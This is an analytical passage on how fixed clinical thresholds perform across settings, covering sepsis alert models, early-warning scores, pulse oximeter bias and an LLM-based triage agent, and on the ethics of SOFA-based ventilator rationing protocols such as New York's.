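A threshold derived from harms is a level of risk, such as 10%, but the software compares a score with a fixed cut-off. A given score corresponds to a given risk only under the conditions in which the cut-off was set. Different patients, another hospital or a biased instrument can change the risk that a score represents, and a staff shortage can change what happens after an alert.

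### When the condition becomes rarer

Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and 5% of patients on the wards using it develop sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, the software flags 40 of the 50 who develop sepsis and about 143 of the 950 who don't, so 22% of its alerts are correct (its positive predictive value). The hospital then extends the alert to wards with healthier patients, of whom only 2% develop sepsis. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the software flags 16 of the 20 who develop sepsis and 147 of the 980 who don't. Staff on these wards get nearly as many alerts per 1,000 patients, but only 10% are correct.

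The threshold is also now wrong for the new wards. Suppose the hospital considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 10%, and patients at the cut-off had a 10% risk on the first wards. On the new wards, patients with the same score have a risk of about 4%, so the cut-off would be right only if a missed case were 23 times as bad as a false alarm. At the hospital's ratio, net benefit falls from 0.024 on the first wards to just below zero on the new ones, which would therefore do slightly better with the alert switched off.

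A calibrated model avoids this problem if its inputs explain why the new patients are healthier, because its risk estimates fall with the true risk and 10% remains the right threshold. With a points total like NEWS2, someone has to move the trigger. Sensitivity and specificity usually change too. As Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a model separates patients less well when the patients are more alike.

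### Drift within one setting

The same thing can happen gradually without anyone moving the software. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, the average risk it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

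If a hospital had ordered extra monitoring at a predicted risk of 8%, and EuroSCORE overestimated every patient's risk by the same proportion in a given year, monitoring would have started at a true risk of about 5.9% in 2001 and 2.9% in 2011. EuroSCORE ranked patients about as well at the end as at the beginning, so an audit that checked only its ranking would have missed the growing overestimate.

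An effective alert can also make its own score inaccurate. If staff treat flagged patients early and prevent half of the deaths, the model will appear to predict twice the true risk. Recalibrating it to the new death rate would lower its predictions. Some similar patients would then fall below the threshold, and staff might not give them the treatment that had been preventing deaths. There is no simple correction, because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

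### The Epic Sepsis Model at different hospitals

Epic, whose electronic records covered 48% of American hospital beds in 2022, released its first sepsis model in 2018. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's coefficients were fixed, so hospitals with very different patients used the same formula.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the positive predictive value as 12%, or about seven false alerts for each true one. The model's AUROC, the probability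 that it scores a random patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for chance.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. That may explain some of the false alarms but not the missed cases, since a higher threshold would have missed even more. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, pointed instead to Epic's use of billing records to identify past cases of sepsis, because hospitals bill differently.

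The same cut-off gave different results in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model raised alerts in only 4.9% of them, and its sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%. The two studies counted cases differently, so their sensitivities aren't strictly comparable. In a separate comparison of hospitals, described in Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

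In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it. The new version was better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

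| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital therefore can't assume that a cut-off will give it the same sensitivity as another hospital. The differences in cut-off don't prove that the model is miscalibrated, because even a calibrated model catches a different share of cases at the same risk when the patients differ. MetroHealth flagged 4% of patients without sepsis and Oregon 12%, yet a flagged patient was less likely to have sepsis at MetroHealth, because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

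These figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although clinicians may already have been treating many of them. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt, so the model could look more accurate than it is. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations used the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the first.

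### Six early-warning scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Using the same stays for every score avoided mixing differences between scores with differences between patients, which happens when scores are compared across hospitals. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient went from an ordinary ward to intensive care or died on the ward.

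The researchers used the original NEWS, with its trigger of 5, as the standard. For each other score, they chose the threshold whose sensitivity for deterioration within 24 hours was closest to that of NEWS. The positive predictive values below are for single observations, and the last two columns count whole stays.

| Score | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
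|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 94 | 17.3% | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | 5 | 9.5% | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| NEWS2 | 6 | 8.7% | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| MEWS | 3 | 8.2% | 131,572 | 13,792 |
| Rothman Index | 41 | 6.9% | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 41 | 6.3% | 121,471 | 13,685 |

eCART, a machine-learning model, caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS with 41,540 fewer stays flagged. The Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index also use AI, but both had lower positive predictive values than NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper. At a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS total of 7, the median warning before deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index. A hospital that chose between these products by whether they used AI would therefore learn very little about how well they work.

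Edelson and Churpek hold patents on eCART, and Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD and has equity in it. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS after the fact, but clinicians could see the Epic and Rothman scores during care and may have acted on them. The comparison between NEWS and the Epic index is less exposed to the conflict of interest because the researchers own neither score.

The table also suggests that revising a score can change how a threshold performs even if the number stays the same. A NEWS2 total of 6 came closest to the sensitivity of an original NEWS total of 5, and a NEWS2 total of 8 came closest to the specificity of a NEWS total of 7. On these patients, a hospital that replaced NEWS with NEWS2 and left the trigger at 5 would have had a more sensitive alert but more false alarms.

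### Oximeters that read too high

How well a threshold works also depends on the instrument that takes the measurement. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin, and skin pigment can affect the reading. An arterial blood sample gives a more accurate figure, but drawing one is painful and staff do it far less often.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oxygen saturation measured by pulse oximeter and by blood sample in patients at the University of Michigan. When the oximeter read 92–96%, the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

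On the standard NEWS2 scale, an oxygen saturation of 91% or less scores 3 points, which triggers a medical review by itself. A saturation of 92% or 93% scores 2, 94% or 95% scores 1, and 96% scores 0. A patient whose true saturation is 87% but whose oximeter reads 96% is scored 3 points too low and doesn't get the automatic review. If the correct total was 5, the chart shows 2, and staff don't have to call the medical team.

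In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility* (2022), Fawzy and colleagues looked for this effect in patients with COVID-19, who qualified for certain treatments at a saturation of 94% or less. Some patients had an estimated true saturation in that range but a higher oximeter reading. Among them, clinicians recognized Black patients' eligibility at a rate 29% lower than White patients'. When clinicians did eventually recognize eligibility, the median delay was one hour longer for Black patients.

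In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that recommended testing oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from 10 people in its 2013 guidance. The recommendations are for makers seeking clearance, and hospitals may keep older oximeters for years.

A machine-learning score can depend on the instrument in ways that are easy to miss. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on age, sex, pain and other characteristics, as well as scanner type and scan urgency, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model seems to have relied heavily on how the hospital took the image, so a new scanner could change which patients cross the threshold.

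### More alerts than staff can answer

The invented hospital in the first section flagged 135 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom deteriorated. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alert has a net benefit of 0.029, provided someone answers every alert. Suppose the response team can see only 60 of the flagged patients. If it answers alerts in no particular order, it will see about 18 of the 40 who deteriorate, and net benefit falls to 0.013. If it sees the 60 with the highest scores, it will see 30 of the 40, and net benefit is 0.027, so ranking patients by score avoids most of the loss.

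*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines realized net benefit as the benefit that remains when capacity is limited, and gives formulas for estimating it before a hospital starts using a model. In one example, a unit has only three free intensive care beds, so once those are filled, other patients above the threshold get no benefit from the prediction. If the hospital can also convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, those beds need a higher threshold, because converting a bed for someone who doesn't need it does more harm than using a free one.

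Flagging a fixed number of patients each day, say the 60 with the highest scores, keeps the workload steady, but the risk at which a patient gets a visit varies. On a quiet day the 60th patient may have a 2% risk, which is too low to justify a visit by the hospital's own weighing of harms. During an outbreak the 61st may have a 25% risk and not get a visit. A fixed risk threshold applies the same standard every day but lets the workload vary. A team can combine the two by seeing the patients above the threshold in order of risk, highest first. Some will still go unseen during an outbreak, but the hospital can count them and use that number as evidence if it needs more staff.

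Hospitals often limit the workload by muting alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. They still recommend muting. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospitalizations at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, which had not tuned the second Epic model to their own patients.

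Tuttle and colleagues used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When they took each patient's highest score, there were about 6 false alerts for each true one. They then checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, and found 24 false alerts for each true one. On this measure the AUROC was 0.62. Muting alerts that followed an earlier one reduced it to 0.53, probably because patients who later developed sepsis often had a false alert first, and the mute then suppressed the true one.

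### Recalibration and scheduled review

If a score no longer matches the risk, a hospital can correct the score or move the threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) sets out how to correct a regression model. The simplest step is to raise or lower all the predictions together so that the average predicted risk matches the observed rate. If the predictions are also too extreme, or not extreme enough, the hospital can re-estimate the weights of the inputs, which takes more data.

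Correcting a model's risk estimates can greatly change how many patients a fixed threshold selects. In a British comparison of two models for predicting heart disease and stroke, both ranked patients almost equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At the same 20% threshold, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the other selected 206.

A hospital can't work out how to correct a threshold from prevalence alone. Doctors in Innsbruck found that a coronary disease model overestimated their patients' risk, even though 44% of them had the disease, compared with 31% of the patients used to develop the model. The higher prevalence might suggest that the model would underestimate risk.

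The main drawback of correcting a threshold locally is the amount of data it takes. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. A small hospital with 1,000 relevant admissions a year, 2% of which end in the outcome, would need ten years to reach that minimum, and its patients would have changed by then. It could pool data with similar hospitals, but the correction would then be less local. The Royal College of Physicians also wanted NEWS to mean the same thing to staff who move between hospitals, and with local thresholds it would not.

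Scheduled reviews would have caught the drift in EuroSCORE long before 2011, but their results are harder to interpret when a hospital has few cases. If a threshold catches 80% of cases and a hospital has 20 cases a year, chance alone means it will catch between 13 and 19 of them in most years. A committee that adjusted the threshold after each bad year would mostly be reacting to chance, and staff would have to keep learning new triggers. A hospital with so few cases would do better to combine several years of data, or to review early when it knows something has changed, such as the laboratory's equipment or the wards that use the alert.

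### Separate thresholds for subgroups

At the Tufts hospitals, the cut-off of 25 caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. It also wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis, compared with under 1% of the younger ones.

Even when a score is perfectly calibrated, a single threshold will usually catch a smaller share of cases among young, low-risk patients than among older ones, because fewer young patients reach it. Lowering the threshold for young patients until it caught the same share in both groups would mean calling a doctor to a young patient while ignoring an older one at higher risk. A separate threshold makes sense if the same score means a different risk in each group, or if a missed case or a false alarm does more harm in one of them.

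The same score may mean different risks at different ages. In the Tufts study, 23% of flagged patients under 34 had sepsis, compared with 14% of those over 69. But these percentages include patients who scored far above the cut-off, and the choice of threshold depends on the sepsis rate among patients who score close to 25. Only 54 patients under 34 had sepsis in the study, too few to estimate that rate well. Dividing patients further, such as by sex or ward, leaves fewer cases for setting each threshold.

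Setting a separate oximeter threshold for each race would be a poor solution. The error varies from one Black patient to another, so a higher oxygen threshold for all of them would lead to unnecessary tests for some and still miss low oxygen in others. The race recorded in a patient's file is also only a rough guide to skin tone. Better oximeters would remove the error itself. With current ones, taking a blood sample when the reading is close to the threshold and the patient looks unwell is more precise than a separate threshold by race, but it takes staff time and causes some pain.

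### Reading trends instead of single limits

A blood pressure of 105 is more worrying in a patient who had 150 yesterday than in one who always has 105. Edelson and colleagues attribute part of eCART's advantage to inputs from the previous 24 hours, such as the highest respiration rate and lowest blood pressure. A hospital can use such trends and still keep a fixed threshold, as eCART does for its final score.

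Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, went further and replaced the limits with an AI agent called Sentinel. It handles readings that patients with chronic illnesses take at home with blood pressure cuffs, oximeters and scales. For each reading, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) looks up the patient's history, medicines and recent notes, then chooses one of four levels of urgency. All eleven authors work at AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel and paid for the study. Two also have university posts, at Stanford and George Washington University.

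The researchers compared Sentinel with two simpler systems. One applied a long list of fixed rules, such as a systolic pressure above 140 or a weight gain of more than 2 kg in two days. The other alerted staff when a reading was unusually far from the patient's 30-day average. Three clinicians voted on each reading, and at least two agreed on 467 of them, including 104 they judged urgent or an emergency.

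| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 98.1% | 59.2% | 102 | 148 |
| Patient's own average | 18.3% | 93.9% | 19 | 22 |
| Sentinel | 88.5% | 85.7% | 92 | 52 |

The system that compared readings with each patient's own average missed more than four in five urgent readings, because a patient whose oxygen is always dangerously low stays close to their average. Removing fixed limits altogether can therefore be worse than keeping crude ones.

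Compared with Sentinel, the fixed rules caught ten more urgent readings and raised 96 more false alarms. They are the better choice if missing an urgent reading is more than 9.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for emergencies but less so for readings that can wait a day. A shorter list of rules might have produced fewer false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show the best that fixed thresholds can do.

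The standard of correctness is also weak. The six clinicians who voted co-wrote the paper, although they couldn't see the agent's decisions, and the three who voted on each reading all agreed only 43% of the time. Kim and colleagues have no data on whether patients fared better or whether Sentinel works equally well across age, sex and race.

Sentinel is also less consistent than a fixed threshold. When researchers ran it five times on each of 100 readings, it assigned the same level every time for 83, whereas a fixed rule would have done so for all 100. The researchers tested only one language model, so the company would need to repeat the evaluation whenever it switched models.

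## Arguments for and against fixed lines in rationing life-saving treatment

A false alarm from a home oximeter takes up some staff time, but giving a hospital's last ventilator to one patient means withholding it from another. H in the threshold formula is then mostly the benefit that the next patient would have received, so the right threshold depends on who is waiting. A patient with a 5% chance of survival should get a ventilator that nobody else needs, but during a surge even a 60% chance may not be enough.

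Even perfect survival predictions wouldn't show which policy for allocating ventilators is fairer. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator and will die without it. Doctors know that one has a 60% chance of surviving with it and the other has a 50% chance. Over 1,000 such pairs, always choosing the patient with the better odds saves about 600 people, but the 1,000 patients with the worse odds have no chance of surviving. Tossing a coin saves about 550 people and gives every patient a chance.

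Which benefit a protocol should count is also an open question. *The Pandemic Allocation of Ventilators Model Penalizes Infants with Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* points out that some adults are more likely to survive than an extremely premature baby, but a baby who survives will probably live longer. A protocol that maximizes the number of lives saved favours those adults, while one that maximizes years of life may favour the baby. Whoever sets a rationing threshold is therefore choosing a principle for distributing treatment as well as relying on a prediction.

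### New York's ventilator protocol

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wrote its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) for an influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918, and other American states widely copied the approach. The goal is to save the most lives, measured by who survives the immediate illness and not by how long they live afterwards. The Task Force rejected first-come, first-served allocation, informal medical judgement and priority for health workers as the main way to choose patients. It also rejected advanced age as a criterion because it considered this discriminatory.

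The patient's own doctor collects the clinical data, and a triage officer or committee that never meets the patient uses it to make the triage decision. The doctor therefore cannot override the protocol.

The protocol for adults begins with exclusion criteria, which are conditions that kill almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. Examples include some cardiac arrests, a traumatic brain injury with no movement in response to pain, and burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less. The list ends with "any other conditions" of that kind, so applying it still requires some judgement. If a patient's records are unavailable, staff may assume that no exclusion applies.

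The triage officer then uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. The measurements are blood oxygen for the lungs, platelets for clotting, bilirubin for the liver, blood pressure for the circulation, creatinine for the kidneys, and a standard scale of consciousness for the brain. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score is worse. According to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, a European working group developed SOFA in 1994 to describe organ failure in patients with sepsis. By 2020 it was also used in ventilator policies for COVID-19, including 20 of the 26 in one survey.

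The score determines a colour, and the colour determines access to a ventilator:

| Colour | Finding at the first assessment | Access to a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Red | SOFA of 0–7, or failure of a single organ | Highest priority |
| Yellow | SOFA of 8–11 | After all red patients |
| Blue | SOFA of 12 or more, or an exclusion criterion | None during a shortage |
| Green | No significant organ failure, or no need for a ventilator | Not needed |

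If there are more red patients than ventilators, the triage officer draws lots among the patients. The officer may not compare their scores, because the Task Force considers patients with scores of 5 and 6 about equally likely to survive. The one exception is that a child may have priority over an adult of the same colour. The Task Force justifies this by citing a strong public preference for saving children.

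A patient who gets a ventilator may still lose it. The officer reassesses everyone after 48 hours, after 120 hours, and every 48 hours after that. At 48 hours, a patient who scores 8–11 and has not improved becomes blue. At 120 hours, a patient who scores 7 or less and has not improved since the last assessment also becomes blue. If a red patient is waiting, the officer takes a ventilator from a blue patient, or from a yellow one if there are no blue ones, and again draws lots if there are several. Red patients keep their ventilators, and the others keep theirs if nobody is waiting.

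The printed 120-hour chart assigns no colour to a patient who scores 8–11. A triage committee could work around the gap, but a programmer turning the protocol into software would have to invent a rule.

### How well SOFA predicted death in COVID-19

Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality*, tested SOFA on the kind of patients that such protocols were supposed to sort. According to ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*, the patients were adults with COVID-19 pneumonia at 18 intensive care units in the south-western United States, all of whom went on to a ventilator after at least four hours of oxygen. The researchers calculated each score from the worst values in the 48 hours before ventilation, because that is when a triage officer would have had to choose.

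Of the 675 patients with enough data, 400 (59%) died or went to hospice. SOFA ranked the patients barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59, and age alone did better, at 0.66.

These patients were too alike for the score to separate them. All had failing lungs, but most had little wrong with their other organs. For example, 72% scored 0 or 1 for the kidneys and 95% scored 0 or 1 for the circulation. The median total was 6, so at least half of these patients would have been classed as red in New York, and a lottery would have chosen among them.

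A study at Henry Ford Hospital, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, reported a far better AUROC of 0.883 in 320 patients with severe respiratory distress from COVID-19. But only 111 of them went on a ventilator, so they probably varied much more in how ill they were than Raschke's patients did, and Raschke's result is the better guide to rationing.

*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020* tested the whole New York protocol on the records of 674 patients on ventilators during the city's first COVID-19 surge. These patients had all received ventilators, so the researchers knew who survived with one. In the simulation, nearly a quarter of them were refused a ventilator or lost theirs over 15 days. Of these patients, 44.4% would have survived with a ventilator. Among the newly intubated patients who received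 a reallocated ventilator, 34.8% survived. If those rates applied to every exchange, 100 reallocations would have led to about ten more deaths.

The reassessments may explain part of this. Patients with COVID-19 often needed a ventilator for more than a week, and one whose score stayed at 4 would have moved into the blue category after five days. Slow recovery may have counted as failure under a rule written for influenza.

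### Errors by race

*Equitably allocating resources during crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) compared SOFA's predictions with actual deaths among 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, of whom 27,644 were Black and the rest White. SOFA's AUROC was 0.68. The score overestimated mortality among Black patients and underestimated it among White patients, which matters because the protocols give the lowest priority to patients who seem likely to die.

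In one simulation, 9.4% of all Black patients, or about 2,600 people, were wrongly left out of the highest-priority group. Ashana explains in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores* that this was about 81% of the Black patients in the lower-priority groups, and calls the simulation "rudimentary". Creatinine is probably part of the problem, because it is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with equally good kidney function. Leaving it out of the score reduced the error.

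Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, applied the bands from New York and from two other protocols, developed in Pennsylvania and Maryland, to 111,885 intensive care stays in 2014 and 2015. Because the three protocols divide the scores at different points, subtracting one band from another gives death rates for narrower ranges:

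| SOFA score | New York colour | White patients who died | Black patients who died | All who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Red | 3.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 6–7 | Red | 11.1% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| 8 | Yellow | 16.6% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| 9–11 | Yellow | 23.8% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| 12–14 | Blue | 43.8% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 15 or more | Blue | 68.6% | 60.6% | 67.4% |

Miller and colleagues found that raising the cut-offs by two points for Black patients would roughly equalize the odds of death among Black and White patients who qualified for treatment. From this, they estimated that New York's red band would wrongly exclude 9.0% of Black patients in a severe shortage.

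That is probably too high. The average for a band depends heavily on patients with very low scores, who would be red wherever the line was. Near the line, Black patients who scored 8 died almost as often as White patients who scored 8, and clearly more often than White patients who scored 6 or 7. This suggests an error of less than one point, although the rates in the table, unlike Miller's estimate, don't adjust for differences between hospitals.

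In the New York City simulation, the protocol did not worsen existing disparities. But *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports that Black patients with COVID-19 in one health system had higher SOFA scores without significantly higher mortality. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients. It is therefore fairly well established that SOFA is biased, but not how many patients would lose a ventilator as a result.

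### Treating like cases alike

Defenders of a fixed line argue that it treats similar cases alike, limits favouritism and is quick to apply. They also argue that the public can debate it before a crisis, and that it spares bedside staff a terrible choice.

The argument from consistency is that two patients with the same prospects should have the same chance of a ventilator, whoever their doctor is. Without a rule, one doctor might favour parents of young children and another might favour whoever arrived first. The Task Force wanted hospitals throughout New York to follow its protocol, partly so that access would not differ greatly from one hospital to another.

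But a fixed line also separates patients who are nearly identical. If two patients each have 6 points from other organs, one with a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL gets 1 more point and is red with 7, while one with a creatinine of 2.0 gets 2 more and is yellow with 8. In a severe shortage, that difference of 0.1 could decide which of them lives. A nurse can still call the doctor about a patient just below a NEWS2 trigger, but a triage officer who follows this protocol can't give a yellow patient a ventilator while a red one is waiting.

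Drawing lots within each colour is meant to stop small differences from mattering. It does this for scores of 5 and 6, which share a colour, but leaves the lines between colours in place. The death rates in the table show how arbitrary the result can be. New York treats patients who scored 0–5 and those who scored 6 or 7 as equal, although the second group died about 7 percentage points more often. It treats the difference between patients who scored 6 or 7 and those who scored 8 as decisive, even though the latter died less than 6 points more often.

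A weighted lottery would reduce this problem. Each patient's chance of winning would fall gradually as their score rose, so someone who scored 8 would have nearly the same chance as someone who scored 7. The lottery would save fewer lives than always choosing the patient most likely to survive, and staff would sometimes have to tell a family that someone with worse prospects had won.

Defenders of fixed lines can fairly reply that discretion also separates similar patients. A doctor who must choose between two such patients will have some reason for the choice, but nobody may ever learn it. A written line at least makes the arbitrary cases easy to find. However, a line is consistent only within the system that uses it. A patient who scores 7 is in the top group in New York but the second group in the Pennsylvania system, and one who scores 8 is in the top group only in Maryland's system.

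### Debating the rule in advance

If a rule is written before a crisis, people can debate it before they know whether it will count against them. The Task Force held 13 focus groups across New York in 2011. Han and Koch (2020) write in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that one of the two aims of the 2015 revision was to reflect the public's values.

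Researchers can also test a written rule in advance, which they can't do with doctors' discretion because the doctors have not yet made their decisions. *Simulating crisis triage* describes a way to test New York's protocol, a revised version of it, a lottery and first-come-first-served allocation on simulated shortages.

The objection to a fixed line is that a precise number can mislead the people debating it. About half of the patients in Miller's study who scored 12 or more survived, and *How common SOFA and ventilator time trial criteria would have performed* calls New York's strategy "unvalidated", yet a line at 11 looks like a measured boundary between patients who can be saved and patients who can't. Not all of the patients in the study were on ventilators, so the survival rate may differ for the people a triage officer would turn away. Still, someone who supports denying ventilators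 to patients with "a high risk of mortality" might change their mind on hearing that about half of them could live.

Miller and colleagues cite evidence that the score also fluctuates enough within hours to change triage decisions, so a patient's colour may depend on when the laboratory ran the tests.

Neither problem justifies keeping the cut-off secret or having none. A committee could publish the proposed cut-off alongside the death rate at each score and the uncertainty in that rate. The public would then debate the real question of how many likely survivors it is willing to turn away.

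### Speed and the facts left out

SOFA uses only six kinds of measurement, most of which intensive care staff already collect. A triage officer can apply the bands in minutes, while a committee that discussed every patient's whole history might not finish before the next patient arrived.

Under a fixed line, the triage officer ignores facts that any doctor would consider. A score of 8 caused by an overdose that will wear off by tomorrow means something different from the same score in the third week of pneumonia. SOFA also estimates a patient's risk of death rather than how much a ventilator would improve their chances. The UK's liver allocation algorithm, by contrast, ranks candidates by an estimate of how much a transplant would help. This difference matters less for ventilators, because most people who need one will die without it, but it does matter for patients who could manage with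 another form of oxygen therapy.

Some triage protocols deliberately leave out facts that predict death. Age predicted death better than SOFA in Raschke's study, but the Task Force still had reason to exclude it, because a protocol that used every predictive fact would soon use poverty and race as well.

*Performance of crisis standards of care guidelines* found that counting chronic illnesses improved predictions only modestly, and that the resulting rule predicted slightly less well for Black patients than for White ones. When Miller and colleagues counted chronic illnesses in the Pennsylvania system, 9.6% of Black patients lost priority, compared with 6.8% of White patients. People who have had worse health care all their lives tend to have more chronic illness, so this rule would also give them less care in a crisis.

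The Task Force seems to have wanted both discretion and fixed rules. It writes that triage officers should decide case by case and consider "all relevant clinical factors", but it forbids them to compare patients of the same colour. The guidelines don't make clear what an officer should do if they think a yellow patient with an overdose has better prospects than a red patient with pneumonia.

### Favouritism, staff and disabled patients

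A doctor with one ventilator might favour a colleague, a donor to the hospital, or the patient they have been caring for all week. Even a scrupulous doctor would have to choose between two patients and then face both families. A fixed rule takes that choice away from the doctor. Clear guidelines also protect health workers from unwarranted lawsuits, according to principles for rationing in New York on the website of the Center for HIV Law and Policy.

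Much of this benefit comes from the separate triage officer and would remain without a fixed line. An officer who never meets the patients could apply medical judgement to anonymous records, and the bedside doctor still wouldn't have to make the decision. The line adds protection against the officer's prejudices, but not against any already built into the score.

Fixed lines based on SOFA scores may disadvantage some disabled patients. The consciousness scale in SOFA gives 1 to 4 points for opening the eyes, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement. A man who has never been able to speak but is fully alert and follows commands gets 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 out of 15. That adds 2 points to his SOFA score for a disability that may not affect his chance of surviving pneumonia. If he would otherwise score 6, the extra points move him from red to the lower-priority yellow category.

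New York's protocol also gives people who use a ventilator at home a strong reason to stay away from the hospital, even when they are seriously ill. It exempts them from triage unless they go to a hospital for acute care, where the triage officer assesses them like anyone else who needs a ventilator. The Task Force considers this a compromise, because triaging everyone on long-term ventilation would lead to many deaths.

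One reply is to have no exclusion criteria. Under San Mateo County Health's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency*, everyone who would ordinarily be eligible for intensive care remains eligible, and clinicians assess each patient individually, so nobody is turned away merely for having a listed condition. This protection is limited because in a severe shortage, giving a patient the lowest priority amounts to excluding them. New York also reassesses excluded patients if ventilators become available, so the two approaches differ mainly in how they treat excluded patients while the shortage lasts.

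Changing the scoring method would do more for the man who can't speak. A protocol could count only the difference between a patient's present condition and their usual one, which would remove his 2 extra points. Someone would then have to establish his usual condition, perhaps by asking his family, which would take longer and bring back some discretion.

### Daniels and Sabin's conditions

The American philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin approached the problem differently in the late 1990s. They argued that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to ration care, so an institution can't make its decisions legitimate by finding a principle that everyone accepts. It can do so by deciding in a fair way. They called their account "accountability for reasonableness" and set four conditions:

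- publicity, meaning that the institution publishes its decisions and the reasons for them;
- relevance, meaning that fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources;
- revision and appeals, meaning that people can challenge a decision and the institution can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments;
- enforcement, meaning that someone makes sure the institution meets the other three.

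New York does fairly well on relevance and well on publicity, since the Task Force published its reasoning at length. Its appeals are much narrower than Daniels and Sabin intended. Before a decision takes effect, a family can object that the triage officer overlooked one of the criteria, but not that the criteria are wrong for this patient. The man who can't speak would therefore have no grounds for appeal if the officer had added up his score correctly. Periodic reviews of past decisions could improve the rule only for later patients.

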